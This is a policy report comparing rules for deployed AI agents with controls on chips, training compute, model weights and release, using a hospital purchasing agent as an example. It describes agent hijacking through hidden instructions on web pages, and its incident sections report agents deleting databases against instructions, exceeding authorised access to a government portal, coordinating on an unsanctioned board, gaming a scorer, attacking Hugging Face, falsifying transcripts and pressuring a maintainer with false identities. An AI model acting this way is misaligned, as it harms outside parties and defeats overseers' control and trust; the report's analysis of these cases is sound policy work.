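# Regulation of deployed AI agents, compared with controls on compute and frontier models

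## What a deployed AI agent is and where rules can apply

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools that change things outside it, with limited human supervision. Businesses use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers, and government departments have begun adopting them. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents (cited in Staufer, Feng et al., 2026, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*).

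National security policy on AI has mostly focused on stages before deployment. Governments restrict exports of advanced chips, ask developers how they manage the risks of their largest models, and try to prevent the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Officials also debate whether the strongest models should need clearance before release. Together these measures are known as frontier controls. Governments could also regulate the deployment layer, meaning the software, accounts, permissions and organisations through which an agent acts on the world. *You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes a growing debate over whether policy should target chips, models or what the AI company Anthropic calls the "capability layer", where organisations deploy, monitor,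 secure and use models. For agents, the choice is whether national security policy should end when a model is released or also cover how agents are used.

### From chatbot to agent

A simple chatbot answers questions with text and usually causes harm only if a person acts on that text, whereas an agent can do harm directly. Staufer and colleagues, who documented 30 widely used agents, contrast a user who runs malicious code that a chatbot wrote with an agent that hacks a website itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, drew a similar boundary in January 2026 when it asked companies and researchers for advice on agent security. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers systems whose actions cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". It excludes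 chatbots, and systems that look up documents before answering, unless someone has set them up to act autonomously.

An AI agent is built on a model, today usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model alone cannot click a button or pay a bill. The software around it, called the scaffold, makes that possible by giving the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, divides this loop into planning, acting and observing. The model produces a plan, the software turns the next step into an action, and the model receives the result as new input. Under the report's definition, a system without this loop is not an agent.

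Tools are functions that the scaffold runs when the model calls them, such as a database query, a web request, an email or a piece of code. Memory keeps earlier conversations and stored documents available from one step to the next. Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that give the agent access to other systems. Credentials can matter as much to a regulator as the model does, because an agent that can move money can do much more damage than one on the same model that can only read a price list.

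*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "execution path" for the sequence of steps an agent takes on a task. The model selects each step during the run, and the same agent may take different paths on the same task. An inspector can read the instructions of an ordinary purchasing program before it runs. Before an agent runs, the inspector can check its tools, permissions and past test results, but not its sequence of actions, which does not exist yet.

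The choice of definition also affects which systems a law would cover. Staufer and colleagues included a system in their index only if it met four criteria for agency: it works with little oversight, it pursues complex goals (in practice, at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions), it can change its environment, and it adapts to new tasks. These criteria are sensible for a research index, but a law that copied them would miss an agent that does one narrow job with powerful credentials, because it does not adapt to new tasks. NIST's definition, which is based on changes outside the system, would include it.

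### A hospital's purchasing agent

A hospital group might buy a purchasing agent to reduce the staff time spent on routine supplies. The software vendor that sells the agent built it on another company's hosted model. An employee instructs the agent to keep eight weeks of surgical gloves in stock at the lowest price that meets the hospital's standards. The agent queries the stock database, finds one site running low, opens several suppliers' websites, compares prices and delivery dates, fills in an order and pays, up to a limit the hospital has set. Its memory holds last quarter's prices and late deliveries. Its credentials include an account in the stock system, logins at the suppliers and access to a payment account.

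Several parties stand behind that one order:

- The **model provider** trained the model and offers it to other companies.
- The **system provider** is the vendor, which wrote the scaffold, chose the tools and sold the finished agent.
- The **deployer** is the hospital group, which puts the agent to work under its own authority and grants it credentials.
- The **cloud host** runs the servers on which the model operates, and perhaps the vendor's software as well.
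- The **supplier** owns the website that the agent visits. It has no contract with the vendor or the model provider, and it may not know that its visitor is software, since most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed do not disclose this to third parties by default.

If the vendor plugged in a price-comparison service or a payment connector, the maker of that tool also has influence over the order. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that such toolmakers are often neither model providers nor system providers under the European Union's AI Act, which relies mainly on contracts to cover them.

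Knowledge is spread just as unevenly. The model provider usually has the most technical expertise, as Gardhouse and colleagues observe, while the system provider and deployer know more about the setting in which the agent works. In the hospital's case, the model provider may not know that its model can spend a hospital's money. The hospital knows the spending limit but cannot inspect the model. No single party in the list has a full view of agent hijacking, an attack that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions hidden in material it reads. For example, a supplier's web page might carry hidden text instructing the agent to change the delivery address or send out stock records.

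### From chip to action

The order for gloves is the last step in a long chain. Chips make a large training run possible, and the run produces the model's weights. The model provider releases the model, either by letting customers use it on servers the provider controls or by publishing the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. The vendor adds a scaffold, the hospital switches the agent on, and the agent places the order. A government could impose a duty at any of these steps, but the duty would fall on different people depending on the step.

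| Link | Who controls it | What a government could require |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Chipmakers, exporters, data-centre operators | Export licences; records of where advanced chips are |
| Training run | Model provider | Notice of runs above a set amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model); tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Weights | Model provider, cloud host | Protection against theft by outsiders and staff |
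| Release | Model provider | A risk assessment, outside testing or a licence before others gain access |
| Scaffold | System provider | Secure design, limits on tools, documentation for buyers |
| Deployment | Deployer, with the cloud host | Narrow permissions, human approval of large payments, monitoring, incident reports |
| Action | Deployer, and the owner of the system that the agent acts on | Proof of authority before an irreversible step; a way to identify the agent and refuse it |

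A control on any of the first four links takes effect before the hospital is involved. Its advantage is that it applies to a few companies rather than to the great many deployers below them. Nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index use GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Some upstream mistakes are also hard to undo. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, warns that once an open model has been released or chips have been exported, policymakers may be unable to repair the damage. Security proposals have followed this reasoning. *After Mythos*, an IAPS policy paper whose title refers to an Anthropic model, recommends that the US National Security Agency extend its industry partnerships to AI developers, data centres and other infrastructure that houses frontier model weights.

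Gardhouse and colleagues accept part of this reasoning. They think it is more efficient to stop a model from producing prohibited content at the source than to have every vendor build the same safeguard. But they argue that a model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines the model with particular tools and deploys it in a particular setting. No one could tell from the chips or the training run whether the hospital's agent has a payment limit of five hundred dollars or five million.

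How a model is released also affects where rules can apply. The hospital's vendor uses a hosted model, so the model provider can cut off access if it learns of a problem. If the vendor had downloaded an open-weight model, the provider could not do this, and a regulator would have to turn to the vendor, the hospital or whoever runs the servers.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes applying rules at the far end of the chain, when an agent produces an irreversible effect, and leaving its planning alone. The hospital's agent might have to present a valid purchase order and a budget approval before payment, much as an employee would. The paper accepts that ordinary technical limits, such as blocking a tool or capping the number of requests, work well for operational constraints. Its proposal instead addresses whether an agent should be permitted to take a consequential step at all.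 The idea fits existing purchasing practice, but it depends on someone controlling the point where the effect occurs.

Who can set the rules depends on the setting, and Reid and colleagues distinguish three. While agents work only inside the hospital's own network, the hospital can set rules for all of them. If it joins a purchasing marketplace where buyers' and suppliers' agents trade under agreed terms, it shares that power with the other members. The open internet has no common authority, and controls there increasingly depend on public infrastructure and collective action. A duty on deployers therefore covers the most in the first setting and the least in the last, where the hospital's agents deal with websites and agents run by strangers.

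### Three meanings of "deployed"

The word "deployed" covers at least three situations, and a law's reach can turn on which of them its drafters had in mind.

In the first sense, a company makes its model or agent available to customers. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, report that California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, both signed in 2025, define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. They also report that developers must publish a transparency report before doing so. In the hospital example, this happens when the model provider opens its model to companies like the vendor. Because the duty falls on the frontier developer, the vendor doesn't have to publish a report when it later sells the agent, nor does the hospital when it switches the agent on. The EU's AI Act instead uses "deployer"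 for whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, which includes the hospital.

In the second situation, internal deployment, the developer uses the system inside its own company. The hospital's use of the agent on its own network does not count, since the hospital did not develop it. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment deserves attention because customers, journalists and competitors cannot see it, and because developers often run internal versions with fewer safeguards. These include "helpful-only" models, which are designed to comply with any request. Developers may also let internal versions write code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

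The laws treat internal use very differently. SB 53 and RAISE require large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They also require a review before a developer uses a frontier model "extensively" in-house, but neither statute defines the word. A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not apply to a system the developer keeps in-house. Pistillo argues that the EU's phrase "putting into service", which includes supply for a company's own use, can cover internal deployment, though he calls the matter an open question. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) found that "deploy", as existing frameworks use it, could in most cases mean more than public or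 commercial release. Because the word can be read either way, it is a poor basis for a security rule.

In the third situation, a developer or an outside evaluator tests what an agent can do, and the test environment turns out to be connected to live systems, as happened in several incidents in 2026. Nobody in the laboratory regards the agent as deployed, but that matters little to the company whose server it enters. Under the California and New York definition, an internal test is not a deployment because it does not make the model available to a third party. The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, though Pistillo finds it unclear exactly which activities that exclusion covers. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but a closed test that reaches a live server by mistake does not clearly count as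 either kind of testing.

NIST's test of persistent outside changes would cover all three situations, because it depends on an agent's effects rather than on who the customer is. But NIST wrote the test to set the scope of a request for advice, and it would be very broad as a trigger for legal duties. It would cover even an agent that adds an appointment to someone else's calendar. A statute that used this test would also need a test for severity.

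### When an agent's failure becomes a security matter

Most agent failures give national security agencies no reason to act. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which an Anthropic agent ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters. The agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. If a supplier's page tricks the hospital's agent into overpaying for gloves, the loss is likewise a matter for contract law, insurance or consumer protection.

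The same weakness becomes a security matter when it threatens something the public or the state depends on. An intruder could attack infrastructure by hijacking the purchasing agent and using its credentials to cancel orders for blood products at every hospital that bought the vendor's software. Espionage is also possible, because an agent with read access to a defence contractor's files could pass them to a foreign intelligence service without anyone stealing model weights or buying a restricted chip. Finally, a government could lose control of its systems if an agency gave an agent administrative rights and officials then could not stop or reverse what it did.

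NIST's request lists hijacking, poisoned training data and deliberately planted backdoors. It also includes models whose behaviour threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system without any attacker or tampering. It describes threats to critical infrastructure and catastrophic harm to public safety as possible future risks rather than present ones.

Governments also deploy agents. Mahmood (2026), who favours faster adoption, writes that many institutions, especially in the US government, are slow to use agents because of legitimate worries about unpredictable behaviour and hijacking. He wants strong security standards and clear guidance so that agencies can move more quickly. A US national security memorandum likewise directs agencies to speed up AI adoption while requiring rigorous testing of the systems they use, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals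 More Cautious AI Governance*. The US government therefore already oversees AI systems after release when its own agencies use them. Private deployers such as the hospital are the harder case. The hospital is both an ordinary buyer of gloves and part of a country's critical infrastructure. Which role matters in a given failure depends largely on the accounts its agent can reach.

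## Controls on chips, training runs, model weights and model release

The frontier controls on chips and training runs are both based on the premise that computing power is the easiest ingredient of AI for a government to control.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sets out three properties behind this premise. Computing power is detectable, because a large training run needs a physical site and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can refuse a buyer the chips. It is also quantifiable, because a developer can count the arithmetic operations in a training run, and the count roughly indicates how capable the model will be. Data and algorithms are harder to control, since people can copy them easily and no common unit measures them. Quantifiability is the weakest of the three properties, because the count measures the work that went into training,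 while regulators use it as a proxy for what the model can do.

### Chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, classifies chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a score that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. Before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply a company headquartered in China or another restricted country, wherever the company was located. After some exporters asked whether the headquarters rule still applied, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that it did.

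A licence requirement can still allow sales. Since 15 January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has reviewed applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, and chips with similar or lower performance, case by case. Previously its default was to refuse them. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) sets demanding conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what customers in the United States have received. An independent US laboratory must check samples before the chips leave. The buyer has to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the exporter has to give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

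By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

Chinese companies could also rent computing time on chips they could not lawfully buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how chip imports rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where data centres could sell such access. BIS responded with an interim rule, released on 16 November 2026, that took effect three days later. Under the rule, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from restricted countries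 access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Operators cannot stay under the limit by splitting capacity between linked sites.

The rule also requires a data-centre operator that bought its chips lawfully to get authorisation if it later starts renting that much computing power to restricted companies. Operators already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't explain, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

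The preamble goes further and covers a data centre whose customer is from an unrestricted country but trains models for, or provides them to, a company from a restricted one. This brings the export rule close to covering the business of hosting models for others. But the rule still depends on where companies are headquartered and how much computing power they use. The rule would not apply if an American hospital's AI purchasing agent, running on the same chips, emptied the hospital's bank account.

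BIS may also be on uncertain legal ground. As WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill to widen its authority over remote access. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered such renting. An operator that challenged the new rule could cite the bureau's earlier advice.

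Congress may write some of these restrictions into statute. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package.

- The **AI OVERWATCH Act** would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a version circulating in November as permanent.
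- The **Chip Security Act** would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The **MATCH Act** would further restrict the sale of chipmaking equipment to China.

Tracking would address a gap in export controls, which assume that officials can check who uses a chip after its sale and can detect diversion through third countries. Ansari notes that the controls provide no means of doing either. One example of the difficulty is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer that was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, and the Commerce Department added it to its trade blacklist only in November 2026.

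### Training runs

A threshold on training compute places duties on the model provider. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and also required cloud companies to report very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ figure to define a frontier model.

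Developers can estimate where a language model will fall with a common rule of thumb:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the individual numbers in the weights, and tokens are the fragments of text that the model reads. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It needs about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

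6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 63% of the EU threshold. The developer could train the same model on almost 24 trillion tokens before crossing it.

If the hospital's vendor builds its purchasing agent on this model, the training compute stays at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the vendor adds a payment tool and when the hospital gives the agent its credentials. Running the model takes only two operations per parameter for each prediction. An agent that reads and writes 50,000 tokens while ordering gloves uses about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly a billionth of the training run, and no training threshold includes those operations.

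The EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on compute figures reported by developers, and Ansari finds that none has an independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies' billing records could help, since they already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Researchers have also built classifiers that recognise AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them against a developer who disguises the work. Electricity use can reveal a large computing site, but not whether it is training AI or running a climate simulation. Chips that count their own operations would give better evidence. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough of them are in use.

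A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly, because training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. Erben and colleagues, whose proposal Ansari discusses, would raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. At the past rate of growth, training runs become ten times larger in about 20 months, so without the reviews, raising the threshold would delay the problem by less than two years.

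### Model weights

A training run is expensive, but the weights it produces can be copied as a file. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies them doesn't need to repeat the training run or obtain the chips used for it. The model provider can't cut off the thief's access, as it could a customer's, or stop the thief from removing the model's safeguards.

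Protecting the weights is therefore mainly up to the model provider and the cloud host. They can encrypt the files, limit which employees can read them, and block unusually large transfers out of the data centre. Transfer limits suit hosted models well because customers receive only outputs such as text, which are usually much smaller than the weights. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to maintain adequate cybersecurity. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. A government can learn from such documents what a company says it does, but this is weaker evidence than an inspection or a test break-in.

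The United States also tried to control the export of model weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers had not published the weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send them to any country, subject to exceptions, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework, and its November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights.

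Theft protection and the abandoned export control do little to restrict open-weight models, since anyone can download them. Weight security also doesn't protect the hospital from agent hijacking, because the attacker wants the agent's access to the payment account and can use it without seeing the weights.

### Release

By testing a model before release, a government can learn what it can do while few people have access to it. In the United States such testing is voluntary. CAISI has agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement.

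President Trump expanded the voluntary approach on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown a notable ability to find and exploit serious software flaws. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a process that works roughly as follows. A developer submits a model, and the government measures its hacking ability with classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government can help choose those partners, but Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the order includes no criteria for selecting them.

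A draft from May allowed the government 90 days of access, though some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed that draft after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against it. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines, but both the draft and the signed order state that they do not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

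A developer can therefore decline to take part. The order's designation also depends on cyber capability, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) explains, so a model with limited hacking ability would fall outside it even if every hospital in the country used that model to buy medicines. For a model that does qualify, the 30 days may end before a vendor has written the agent's scaffold or a hospital has chosen the agent's permissions.

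Two state laws, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require a developer to explain to customers and regulators, in a transparency report, how it assessed a new model. But the developer does not need a regulator's permission to release the model.

How long the state laws will last depends partly on Congress. Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft in June that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, by November Representative Lori Trahan was reworking another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

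### Capability gained after training

A model's capability can keep growing after training ends, even though its training compute is fixed by then. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) identifies three ways this happens: running more inference, building better scaffolds, and compressing the model to run on smaller machines.

**More inference** means letting the model work longer on a problem or try it many times. If a model solves a task in 10% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real attempts tend to fail for similar reasons, so the gain is usually smaller. The user also has to pay for all 20 attempts and recognise the successful one. This is easy for many hacking tasks, because an exploit either opens the system or doesn't, but harder for tasks such as judging which supplier will be reliable next winter.

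Ansari writes that a capability which needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass may need only 10²⁴ if the model can make up the difference with more compute at inference. These figures illustrate the possible scale, and the real trade-off will vary by task. But even a much smaller reduction in training compute could keep a model below a legal threshold.

**Better scaffolds** change what the same weights can do. The hospital's vendor might give its agent a longer memory and a tool for writing and running code. The agent could then write a program to search thousands of supplier pages, which it could not do before. Because this involves no new training run or model release, neither the training thresholds nor the release controls require anyone to reassess the agent. Pre-release tests may also understate what the agent can do if the evaluators used a simpler scaffold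 than the vendor's.

**Compression** makes a model cheaper to run. A developer can store each parameter with fewer bits, or train a small model to imitate a large one. At four bits per parameter, the 140-gigabyte model shrinks to 35 gigabytes, small enough for a powerful workstation. Compression often makes the model somewhat less accurate, but someone with an open-weight or stolen model can compress it and run it without renting from a cloud company, using far fewer chips than the roughly 750 that trigger the November export rule.

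Developers can also keep the training count itself low. Pistillo and Villalobos, cited by Ansari, list four ways to do this: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of inference. Lawmakers can address some of these by counting more of the training, as SB 53 does by including a developer's later fine-tuning in the total. Heavy inference is harder to capture because it requires no extra training compute.

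### Thresholds as a first filter

Some critics conclude that compute is the wrong measure. In Ansari's summary, Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Watson would replace this single measure with a weighted set of indicators.

Defenders of compute thresholds claim less for them than critics sometimes suggest. Pistillo and colleagues consider thresholds practical, but think they need to be combined with capability tests and monitoring after release. Erben and colleagues propose a detailed method for measuring and updating the EU threshold, but accept that enforcement at the inference stage remains an open problem. Ansari keeps thresholds as a "pre-screen", a low-effort way to decide which models deserve a closer look.

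This limited defence is convincing. A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts, when nobody can yet test the model, and a regulator can then concentrate on a handful of companies. If the threshold covers a harmless model, the main result is an unnecessary assessment. Missing a dangerous model is more worrying, and changing the threshold does not fix that problem. Lowering the EU threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP would bring in the 70-billion-parameter model and many others like it, but the threshold would still not measure extra inference or better scaffolds.

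Controls on inference could fill part of that gap, but many are not ready to be relied on alone. Ansari rates 20 of them and finds that 15 use technology already in commercial use. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the safeguards built into it. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven, agreed exactly on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

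## What incidents and tests show about where harm arises

Most frontier controls end at a model's release. They work best if the danger comes from what a new model can do, and less well if it comes from the access and tasks people give the model afterwards. Incidents from 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence about where the danger lies. In some, an agent harmed the company using it. But several of the most serious happened while AI developers were testing agents or using them for research, with no customer involved.

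### Agents in customers' hands

Anthropic detected an espionage operation on its service in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work independently, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. That figure is Anthropic's own estimate, which an outsider could not check without the company's records. People mainly chose the targets and oversaw key decisions, according to the news site UA.News in *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming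 a Threat to National Security* (2026).

The group used a product Anthropic had already released. It didn't need to steal model weights or buy restricted chips, so controls on those had no effect. Anthropic could notice the operation because Claude is a hosted model. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no model provider would have been watching.

In other customer cases, nobody intended harm. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 inside the programming tool Cursor, had misinterpreted a routine task. The mistake did so much damage because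 the agent could also access the backups.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from July 2025. A coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze (a period when nobody is supposed to change the software), despite repeated instructions to leave it alone. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, also lists an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that reportedly deleted most of the files in a start-up founder's home directory.

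The hospital's purchasing agent could do the same to the stock database if the hospital gave it permission to delete records. A test before the model's release might show that the model sometimes misreads instructions, but not whether a particular hospital keeps its backups out of the agent's reach.

### Agents in developers' own research

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government portal for health-system statistics. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and said the agent had reached public and non-public files.

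According to UA.News, the breach happened during OpenAI's research, when the agent exceeded its authorised access while working on a task. A government investigation found that patients' confidential data had not been compromised. Officials took the portal offline and moved the information to a more secure environment. In November, the government announced mandatory safety standards for developers of the most powerful models.

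Nobody in Australia had deployed this agent, so no Australian deployer could have narrowed its permissions or monitored it. A hospital could be in the same position as the portal's owner just by having a website, even if it never bought an agent.

OpenAI's research agents may have affected other outsiders too. Researchers cited in the AI Incident Database's entry on *DSEWiki* say that agents apparently linked to the company made thousands of edits to a German programming wiki in May 2026 and used it to coordinate with one another. The link to OpenAI is less certain than in the Medicare case, which the company reported to the government.

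### Tests that reached real systems

The best-documented case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got onto the internet and compromised parts of both OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model. The model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and was running with reduced safeguards.

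OpenAI also invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives this account:

- OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files.
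- The main board's first message dates from 8 July. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and about 700 agents took part.
- The attack wound down on 12 July after many agents' runs ended. METR does not know why so many stopped at once.

The people who built the test had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. The agents then looked for ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

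METR discloses most of the investigation's limits itself. It took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI chose the period under study and could redact non-public information. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read and delegated much of the work to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. METR also admits that while drafting and editing, it kept in mind that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

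OpenAI's own 37-page technical report covers events that METR did not examine. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, and that agents had accessed other companies' systems as well. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack. These admissions are fairly credible because they embarrass the company. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This claim warrants more caution because it favours OpenAI, METR did not check it, and it does not show that the guardrails would have stopped the attack.

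Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some as early as April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave agents from Anthropic and OpenAI a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 19 in total. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, recounts that one agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

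This is the only one of the main cases with a published number of attempts, which gives a rate of about 8% of runs. But the institute had allowed internet access and switched off some of the providers' safeguards to test the agents at their most capable. The rate for a purchasing agent with its safeguards on could be very different.

### Sorting the cases by setting and cause

The table sorts the main cases by where the agent was working and the main cause. "Excess permission" means the agent had access that its task did not need or that nobody meant to give it.

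| Setting | Malicious user | Excess permission | Agent exceeding its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Customer use** | Espionage campaign with Claude (2025) | PocketOS database and backups (2026) | Replit database (2025) |
| **Internal use or training** | None of these cases | None of these cases | Medicare statistics portal (2026) |
| **Test** | None of these cases | Anthropic's three breached organisations (2026) | Hugging Face (2026); UK AI Security Institute runs (2026) |

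Assigning each incident a single cause takes some judgement. The PocketOS agent also misread its task, and the Replit agent could delete the database only because it had access. Anthropic's case is classed under excess permission because a misconfigured evaluation let the models reach real organisations. The UK institute gave its agents internet access on purpose, so the problem was how the agents used it.

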